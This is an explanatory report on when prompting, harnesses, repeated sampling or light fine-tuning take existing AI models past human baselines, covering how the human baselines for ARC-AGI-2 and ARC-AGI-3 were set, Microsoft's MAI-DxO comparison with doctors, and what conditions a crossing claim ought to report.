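# When prompting, tools or light fine-tuning take an existing AI model past a human baseline

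## How a finished model can pass a human baseline

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers often compare these models with people by giving both the same test. The human baseline is the score that a specified group of people reached under specified conditions, and a crossing is the first time an AI system scores above it. A crossing often requires a new model, but since 2022 some models have passed a human baseline months after their training ended, because somebody found a better way to ask the questions, built a better program around the model or gave it a little extra training. In such cases, it can be unclear whether the model really beat people, what made the difference, and whether the crossing should be dated to the new result or to the day the developer finished the model.

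### What training leaves behind

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. A very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines how strongly each unit acts on the next. Developers set these values in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence, which starts with pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and when the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained for a particular use.

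Post-training then adapts the base model for use. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a small dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a set of radiological images. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes those that earn a reward more likely. The reward can come from people who rate answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

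After training, when someone types a question, the network runs on that text and produces more text without changing its parameters. A better question can still get a better answer, because the same parameters produce different output for different input.

There are two complications. Developers keep updating their products after release, often by more fine-tuning, so one product name can cover several sets of parameters. Light fine-tuning also changes the parameters, even though it takes very little compute compared with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger models. It is hard to tell whether so little training uncovers a skill the model already had or adds a new one.

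### One set of parameters, several scores

A test score measures a model together with the setup used to test it, although headlines credit the score to the model. The setup includes the prompt, which is the text the tester gives the model. It often includes a harness, also called a scaffold, which is a program that feeds the model inputs, keeps its memory, gives it tools and checks its answers. It also includes a sampling budget, which is the number of answers the tester draws. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a tester can take the first answer or draw a hundred and choose among them. The last part is the test itself, with its own marking rules. Changing any of these can change the score, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

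In a hypothetical example, adults with pencil and paper average 70% on a test of four-step arithmetic word problems. A developer releases a model in January, and it scores 45% when testers ask it for only the answer.

In June, someone tells the model to write out its working first. It now gets each step right nine times in ten, so it solves a whole four-step problem with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is still below the adults' score. In September, someone else runs the model three times on each problem and accepts an answer only when at least two runs agree. If the runs err independently and the problems are equally hard, the share of correct answers is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is 66%, which comes to about 73%. The model therefore passes the human baseline in September, although its parameters have not changed since January.

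A model asked for only the answer has to get through all four steps before it writes anything. Writing out the working helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model works from next. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that replied immediately answered with a sugar cube. Another first wrote out candidates, including a pencil and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The second system had been trained with rewards for such reasoning, but researchers found in 2022 that a prompt alone could have a similar effect on older models. They tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which models had trailed the average human rater.

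Elicitation means getting a trained model to show a skill it already has. A latent capability is a skill that the model's parameters support but ordinary use does not show. In the example, four-step arithmetic was latent in January, and a prompt elicited it in June. The September vote is less clear-cut because it used three attempts on each problem, while each adult had one. If the harness had sent the sums to a calculator, the score would have risen again, but partly because of the calculator. We can also learn little from one example about capability overhang, the gap between what existing models could do with the best elicitation and what people have seen them do.

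### Why people time crossings

Interest in when AI passes human baselines is older than language models. It comes from a dispute about the human range, the span of performance on a task from beginners to the best people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that this span is tiny on any objective scale of intelligence. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) explained what would follow. If the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial beside the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, AI might cross it in a day, and the world would get almost no warning. A forecaster who expected AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030 and an ordinary person in 2040 might then see it match Einstein a day later, rather than in 2050.

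AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, used historical records to measure how long AI took to cross the range of human performance. Chess has the best measure, the Elo rating, which is based on players' results against one another. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957 a program was rated about 800, a beginner's rating. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, while the best human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The end date is not 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. The start date is less certain than the end date because it relies on a diagram in a book by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got the numbers.

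Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players at Go. The start date is again partly guesswork, because the first Go programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings, but informed guesses put them past human beginners by 1987. The period ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October, a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. In English draughts, AI took about 38 years to cross the human range and finished in 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*.

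Image classification went much faster. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in its best-known contest a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and a few friends, five people in all, took the test with no time limit. Their median score was 81%, a 19% error rate. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. For trained human level, the group used the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. That annotator had a 5.1% error rate, and a network got below it in 2015. The measured time from untrained to trained human level is therefore three years, though it is based on only five volunteers at the lower end and one person at the upper end.

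AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses the longer of these durations as evidence against a narrow human range, with two caveats. Most of the cases are board games, and people would differ widely in skill however hard or easy it is to build a better mind. Alexander found the data convincing but thought they could support two different conclusions. If the human range is vast, steady progress will need a long time to cross it in common sense or scientific planning, as it did in chess. But evolution crossed that range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. The durations are evidence against AI crossing the human range in a day on narrow skills, but much weaker evidence about the pace for a general system.

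*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses technical and scientific tests to place general AI models and groups of people on the same difficulty scale. The trend line of the leading models passes the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist (someone with advanced education in another field) in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. Most of the human groups were placed using only two to four scores each, so the dates are less precise than they appear.

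### When the result comes after the training

AI Impacts dated each system by its result, such as a match, a rating, a contest entry or a paper. This causes little trouble for Rybka or AlexNet, because each was built for one task and tested on that task, and anyone who wanted a much better result generally had to build a better program. But a general model can set a new record without new training, because its developers don't train it for any single task and other people keep finding new ways to run it.

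The hypothetical arithmetic model therefore has two candidate dates, January for the parameters and September for the result. AI Impacts' practice would give September. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab plots models by release date, so its chart would show the September score at January. Both dates are defensible, since January is when parameters good enough for the performance first existed and September is when someone could first get it. The eight-month difference is negligible compared with the 30 years for Go, but it is more than half of the fifteen months between the Policy Lab's generalist and expert crossings.

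A claim that an existing model has passed a human baseline raises five questions. Their order matters, because it only makes sense to ask when the model passed the baseline once it is clear that it did.

1. The baseline. Which people took the test, and what did they score? *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took its question from AI Impacts, set beginner level on ImageNet at about twice the usual human error rate and superhuman level at half of it. The crossing then ran from 2013 to 2017, where AI Impacts had 2012 to 2015. In poker the same project found no beginner mark at all, because programmers had tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs.

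2. Equal terms. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, gave about 21 years for that video game, ending with the 2018 win of DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional. Korzekwa added that the program compares less well if it may not issue commands faster than a person can. For language models the usual trouble is time, tools and the number of attempts.

3. The cause. Something changed between the lower score and the higher one. It may have been the prompt, the number of samples, the harness or some fine-tuning, and it may have been a quiet update to the model under its old name. A better prompt points to a skill that was already there. An update may have brought a new one.

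4. The date. This can go wrong even with no elicitation in the picture. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, reported that software took around ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level. The first program on that page dates from 1996, though, and the expert-level one from late 2016.

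5. The meaning for speed. This comes last because a duration carries the errors of both its end dates, and because the cause decides what kind of progress the duration measures. The rise of the arithmetic model from 45% to 73% is eight months of progress in prompting and sampling. It is no evidence that anyone got better at training models in that time.

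## Choosing the human baseline

Setting a human baseline means deciding who takes the test, how many people try each item, whose results to leave out and how to turn the rest into one number. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, these decisions can put the human score anywhere from about 50% to 100%. Several AI scores from December 2025 fall inside that range, so whether they pass the human baseline depends on how it was set.

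### Which people, and which number

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, put the average person at 64.2% on the public ones. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, well above the average person but well below the two people who took the private puzzles.

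The right group of people to compare AI with depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the tasks under the same conditions as the AI. That would suit a claim that AI has reached the level of an ordinary adult, but a claim that AI can do a radiologist's job needs a comparison with radiologists.

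The next decision is how to combine the scores. A mean is easy to understand, but it includes people who barely tried. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test of 517 people recruited online, with 20 attempts at each problem. The researchers thought much of the variation came from effort rather than ability, so they defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem. This limits the effect of low-effort attempts, but because different people supply the high scores on different problems, the combined baseline can be higher than any participant's own score.

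A panel score credits people with a task if at least two of them solve it. On *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy problems, the average person solved 69% of the tasks and the panel score was 96%. A model that scored 80% would beat the average person but not the panel.

Such gaps are unsurprising, because a panel gets many tries. Suppose nine people attempt a task and each has a 53% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.47⁹ − 9 × 0.53 × 0.47⁸, or about 99%, even though no member has more than a 53% chance alone.

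### ARC-AGI-2

For the second set of puzzles, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person between November 2024 and May 2025. They had varied professional backgrounds, and none of the factors they reported, such as programming skill, was clearly related to their results. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

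The panel's score of 100% follows from this rule, because ARC Prize dropped the tasks that would have lowered it. The leaderboard reproduced in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains the 100% as "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it". That is easy to misread, since Chollet and colleagues put the number of people who worked on each task at between 2 and 10.

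With so few people per task, some very hard tasks get in by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that two or more of nine testers will solve it. If they do, the measured success rate will be at least 22%, twice the true rate. ARCANA keeps the eight tasks that fewer than two people solved, which is why its human panel reaches only 96%.

There are several figures for the average person's score. The usual one is 60%, which ARC Prize's launch announcement gives for the semi-private tasks, a set of 120 that ARC Prize keeps unpublished but sends to AI companies' servers for testing. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those from tasks that were left out of the benchmark. They also report 66% of attempted test grids, and 75% when they average the results task by task. The 75% probably includes the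 public training tasks, where the team put puzzles that most people found easy, so it is a poor baseline for the semi-private set.

All these averages partly measure effort. The team counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a puzzle and moved on was recorded as failing it. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solution, which made skipping the hard puzzles a sensible way to earn money.

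A separate estimate uses the paper's chart of how many people solved each task, which works out to about 4.8 solvers per task on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the study, reports that about 9 to 10 people attempted each task on average. Dividing solvers by attempts gives 48% to 53%, so by this estimate the average person scores 53% or lower.

The number of attempts is the weak point. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, only about 7.3 per grid. That average covers every candidate task, and the semi-private tasks may have had more. If they also averaged 7.3, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 66%. The average person's score on the semi-private set is therefore between 48% and 66%, and the usual 60% is a reasonable choice.

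The table compares scores from December 2025 with these baselines. The two GPT-5.2 scores come from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) give both Gemini scores in *ARC Prize 2025*, one for the model alone and one for the model inside a harness built by the company Poetiq. The last row is from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and refers to the public tasks.

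| AI system | Score | Above 48%? | Above 53%? | Above 60%? | Above the panel's 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | no | no | no | no |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | yes | no | no | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness (public tasks) | 75% | yes | yes | yes | no |

The three scores between 52.9% and 54.2% are best read as ties with the low estimate. Each of the 120 tasks is worth about 0.8 points, and GPT-5.2 Thinking missed the 53% mark by 0.1 points. If the tasks are a random sample of the puzzles ARC Prize might have used, a score near 54% also has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

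The 75% is a much stronger result. The Decoder called it "well beyond human level performance", which is true compared with the average person but not with the panel. The 75% and the 60% come from different sets of tasks, but this matters little because ARC Prize matched the sets' average human accuracy to within one percentage point. On the semi-private tasks, the system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* led the leaderboard on 3 February 2026 with 72.9%, above the whole range from 48% to 66%. For the semi-private set, choosing a baseline of 53% instead of 60% can therefore move the date when AI passed it from February back to December.

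A panel score of 100% shows that the tasks are solvable, but it can't serve as a human baseline for a model to pass, because no system can score higher.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The team excluded sessions in which people rushed with little effort, often abandoning hard games for easy ones. It attributed this to people misunderstanding the $5 bonus.

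The score measures how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The score then depends on h, which was at first the action count of the second-best person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether the shortest route stayed open, so the baseline reflected luck. ARC Prize therefore changed h to the median action count among the people who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. These changes raised scores for people and AI by only about half a percentage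 point.

The new baseline is higher than an average player's performance because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Suppose ten people play a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 80 actions. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so the baseline h is 40. The two fastest players score the maximum of 115%, the third scores 100% and the fourth scores 25%. The six who didn't finish score 0%. The average across all ten players is 35.5%, compared with 100% for matching the baseline.

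The real games are close to this. In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In one game only two of twelve players completed the last level, so the median finisher was one of the best two players in the group. But on easy levels that nearly everyone completes, the median finisher is close to a typical player.

OpenAI used the same kind of data to estimate that an average tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The company had an interest in a low human score, because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had just done badly on the benchmark. But the figure is plausible given how many plays ended in failure, and others can check it against the replays ARC Prize has published. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result in that work was 38.3%, below both the average tester and the official human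 baseline. A system that scored 60% would have beaten the average tester but still looked far below human level on the official scale.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism is partly right, because the 100% is true by definition and the paper gives no average human score to compare with it. But the accusation of p-hacking goes too far, since ARC Prize discloses both the selection rule and the formula, and an AI score below 1% would be far behind people on any of these measures. The definition matters more as AI scores rise, but GPT-6 Astra's result was high enough to pass both standards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the baseline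 on 96.0% of levels.

### What published baselines leave out

ARC Prize's studies are unusually large and far better documented than most human baselines. Readers can argue about the denominator only because ARC Prize reported so much, and its *Official Testing Policy* links to the human data for both benchmarks.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, so about one in five gave both. Only one report mentioned a time limit for its human participants. The missing details don't prove that the studies were careless, as Kang and colleagues point out, but without them a reader can't tell which studies were careful.

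They also tested how much such details matter by giving 960 of these questions to people under four viewing conditions. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, before they knew the question, got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models that took the same questions, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second. So whether the other seven were above "human level" depended on the viewing conditions, which almost no benchmark report describes.

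Developers' own reports have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, including rules for human baselines. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the whole standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The sample is small, and the reports are more than a year old. In a neighbouring field, where people rate AI-written texts, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* and also found that details of the human evaluation were frequently missing.

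### What a crossing claim must state about its people

STREAM's rules are a good start for any claim that AI has passed a human baseline. Under these rules, a report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It must also justify the human figure if that figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the AI's score.

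The ARC cases call for three additions:

- The number of people who attempted each item, since a total of 407 participants can hide a task that only two people tried.
- Whose results the testers excluded and what counted as an attempt. People who gave up can appear as failures, as in ARC-AGI-2, or drop out of the baseline altogether, as in ARC-AGI-3.
- Whether the human results helped to select the items. If they did, the human score is partly a product of the selection.

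GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, while the average paid member of the public scored about 60%, so the model had not yet passed that human baseline. The human average comes from a study of 407 people in which no more than ten attempted any one task. ARC Prize had removed the tasks that fewer than two participants could solve.

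## Matching tools, time and attempts between people and AI

An AI with a search engine and a hundred attempts at each question may beat people who had one attempt and no way to look things up. Whether this counts as passing the human baseline depends on what is being claimed. Unequal conditions can also favour people. In the earlier arithmetic example, the adults had pencil and paper, while the January model had to answer immediately. The June prompt let the model write out its working, which made the comparison fairer.

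A mismatch in tools, time or attempts weakens a claim only if it helps the side that won. If a model with no search engine beats people who have one, a second test on equal terms isn't needed to support the claim that the model is better at the task.

### Three standards for tools

There are three reasonable ways to set the terms:

- Neither side has tools. This compares what people carry in their heads with what a model has stored in its parameters, so it suits claims about knowledge and reasoning.
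- Both sides have the same tools. This shows who gets more out of the same resources. It suits tasks where using the tools is part of the skill, such as research on the web.
- Each side has its normal working tools. A doctor has reference books and colleagues, and an AI system has whatever its developer built into it. This shows which of them would do the job better, which is what a hospital or an employer wants to know.

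The same result can meet one standard for beating a human baseline and fail another. A model with a calculator may do the accounts better than a clerk without one, but that doesn't mean the model is better at arithmetic. Giving the clerk a calculator too would make the comparison equal, but the test would no longer measure arithmetic.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system against doctors

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as experienced doctors. MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes.

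In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The test-taker starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the test-taker asks for it. If the test-taker orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model marks the final diagnosis. Microsoft's own doctors re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the marking model on five.

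The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same text interface as the AI and made 764 diagnoses.

| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
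| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so including the other cases doesn't give it an advantage.

The models outscored the doctors even without the MAI-DxO harness. GPT-4o, with a minimal prompt, beat even the best doctor, who scored 41%, and spent less on tests than the average doctor. o3 alone accounted for about nine-tenths of the gap between the doctors and the best version of MAI-DxO. Adding the standard panel raised o3's score by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut testing costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

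Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or online medical sources. The cases are published online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) add that the doctors also worked without colleagues or textbooks, "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

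The AI could already have seen the answers if its training data included the cases. To check for this, the team held back the 56 most recent cases until the system was finished. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO with o3 still got 83.9% of the 56 right. The study was therefore a reasonably fair comparison without tools.

The MAI-DxO study was less suitable as evidence about medical practice. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the study denied doctors their usual resources, that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions and that the cases were unusually difficult. The small number of doctors is the weakest objection, because the gap is so large that a few more generalists would hardly close it. The choice of cases matters more, because none of the patients was healthy and the test therefore could not show how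 often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Nori and colleagues concede this and call their figure for doctors a first approximation.

The objection about resources can be tested. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) gave 20 doctors cases from the same journal and asked each for up to ten possible diagnoses. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 34% to 36% of the time when they worked unaided, and 44% after they used search engines and other references. Some of that gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time. Google's medical model reached 59% on its own.

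Microsoft's researchers later used their own benchmark to test how much references help doctors. The study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO scored 83%, generalists without references scored 22%, and generalists with textbooks and web search scored 36%, according to *Better Than a Doctor*, a Korean news report (Park, 2026). References therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. If any of the doctors found the original cases online, the 36% is too high.

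In another set of experiments, the doctors had the advantage in tools. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with results from earlier studies in which doctors could use conventional resources. On five cases about managing a patient's care, the median score was 89% for the model and 34% for the doctors. On six diagnostic cases, the medians were 97% and 74%, but with so few cases the estimated difference of 20 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 41.

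In those earlier studies, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% on management and 76% on diagnosis, hardly better than doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 42% and 92%. McDuff and colleagues also found that doctors using Google's model did worse than the model alone. Giving people and AI the same tool doesn't ensure that both can use it well.

On these cases, AI has outperformed individual generalists with or without references. No result here shows that it has outperformed the specialists or teams who would normally handle such patients, an objection Park attributes to the news site TechCrunch. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is a single doctor or a whole hospital team. The evidence comes from written cases, and EconoTimes notes that the newer study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing the system's recommendations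 with those of doctors, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

### Time and attempts

The doctors in Microsoft's first study had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case and completed about 36 each, or roughly seven hours of difficult work. Some may have given up on cases they could have solved with more patience. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so giving people and models the same time limit does not guarantee equal effort.

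When a model gets several attempts, the main issue is who chooses the answer that counts. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@10, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But someone or something still has to pick out the correct attempt. If the tester does so with the answer key, the 97% can't be compared with the score of people who submitted one answer each. If the system chooses, it has also submitted one answer, and the extra attempts count as part of the resources it used.

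In the best version of MAI-DxO, several simulated panels investigate the case separately, and another panel picks the final diagnosis. This is a fair way to get one answer, but the closest human equivalent is a group of doctors who work separately and a colleague who chooses among their diagnoses, and the study had no such group. Nori and colleagues add up the costs of the tests ordered by all the panels because the patient would have to undergo all of them.

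McDuff and colleagues matched attempts by allowing people and the model ten diagnoses each. The model's ten included the correct one in 59% of cases, and its first diagnosis was correct in 29%.

### Forecasting with the web on both sides

Forecasting makes it easier to compare people and AI on equal terms, because both can search the web but can't look up the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

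*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for information, produces several forecasts and combines them. The researchers tested it on questions from competitive forecasting platforms, all published after the models' training data ended. On average, the system was nearly as accurate as the human crowd's combined forecast, and in some settings it was more accurate.

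A crowd's average forecast is harder to beat than a typical forecaster's because averaging cancels some of the individual errors, so an AI can beat most of the people in a crowd and still lose to their average. If each forecast has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ten people make fairly independent errors, with ρ = 0.2, averaging cuts the error variance to 28% of the individual level. Ten forecasts from one model are likely to share more of their errors, and with ρ = 0.8 averaging cuts the variance only to 82%.

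*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) describes a system that could also run simulations in Python and reports human-level performance from a small group of AI agents without fine-tuning. Both results are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how current models compare with people.

When people and an AI system can both search the web, the system may still see later news. If researchers test it on forecasting questions that have since been settled, they must keep it from reading news published after the people made their forecasts. Even a few days' extra news can make a question much easier.

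### Code and cost on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tries to give people and AI the same test. Its policy is to leave tools such as code execution off by default and to declare any that it turns on. On ARC-AGI-3, people can take the same actions as the AI, using buttons and keys.

ARC Prize made an exception when it ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the run measures the model and its tools together.

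The caution is right, but Astra still passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, because it also beat the baseline for number of actions in a harness that only helped it keep track of its earlier reasoning. The PRO-LONG run is better evidence of what Astra can do as a programmer. A fair human comparison for that run would be people who can program and have a computer.

ARC Prize also compares costs. It paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35 ($30 in fees plus the $5 bonus). The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay people for roughly 535 finished games.

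For a customer deciding whom to pay, the human fee is a better comparison with the AI's $18,817 price than the cost of the energy a brain uses. ARC Prize puts the electricity equivalent of that energy at 0.067 cents per game, and using this as the human cost makes the result look very different. But it should be compared with the cost of the electricity used by the AI's chips, because the $18,817 also covers hardware and profit.

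### Equal constraints or useful work

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the main argument for matching test conditions between people and AI. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they know about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Similarly, a difference in performance between people and machines may come from the constraints of the test rather than what either side knows.

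Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One experiment gave people a machine's limits. Image-recognition networks that could answer only from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, even though the networks' mistakes had looked very unhuman.

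Elicitation depends on the same distinction, because a poor prompt can hide a model's skill much as clumsy hands can hide a baby's knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction directly to language models. The distinction also helps explain why identical conditions are not always fair. People remember what happened earlier in a game, while a model may lose that information between requests unless its harness lets it keep notes. Taking the notes away would make the tools more equal, but the test would then measure the model's lack of memory.

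One objection is that people use tools to do useful work. Consulting textbooks is part of practising medicine, and a patient has no reason to care whether a diagnosis came from memory. Firestone's argument is compatible with this objection, because it concerns whether people and machines think alike. The paper sets aside the engineering goal of building machines that work.

Each side is therefore right about a different claim. A comparison meant to show that a model knows more medicine than a doctor should put both under the same constraints, while one meant to show that it would diagnose patients better should let the doctor use books, search engines and colleagues. Microsoft's first study was designed to test raw performance, and only the later one gave doctors some of their usual tools.

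### Conditions to report

A reader can judge which claim a result supports only if the report describes the conditions for both sides.

| Condition | What to report for people and AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Any search, reference works, code, notes or AI assistance | References raised generalists from 22% to 36% |
| Access to answers | Whether people could find the answers online, and whether the AI's training data may have included them | Microsoft held back its 56 newest cases |
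| Information | What each side saw, and up to what date | A later forecast can draw on more news |
| Time | The limit, the time used and any reason to hurry | Doctors spent 11.8 minutes per case |
| Attempts | How many answers each side produced, and who chose the one that counted | A 30% success rate becomes 97% if a tester picks the best of ten |
| Individual or group | Whether the score belongs to one person, a team or a combined crowd | Halawi and colleagues compared their system with a crowd |
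| Cost | Fees for people, the price of the AI run and any resources used during the task | o3 alone ordered far more expensive testing than the doctors |

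## Raising scores by prompting and repeated sampling

Better prompts alone have taken models past human baselines on reasoning puzzles, on questions about other people's beliefs and in a Turing test. Repeated sampling can raise scores even more, but some of the biggest gains depend on the tester having the answer key.

### Worked examples and instructions

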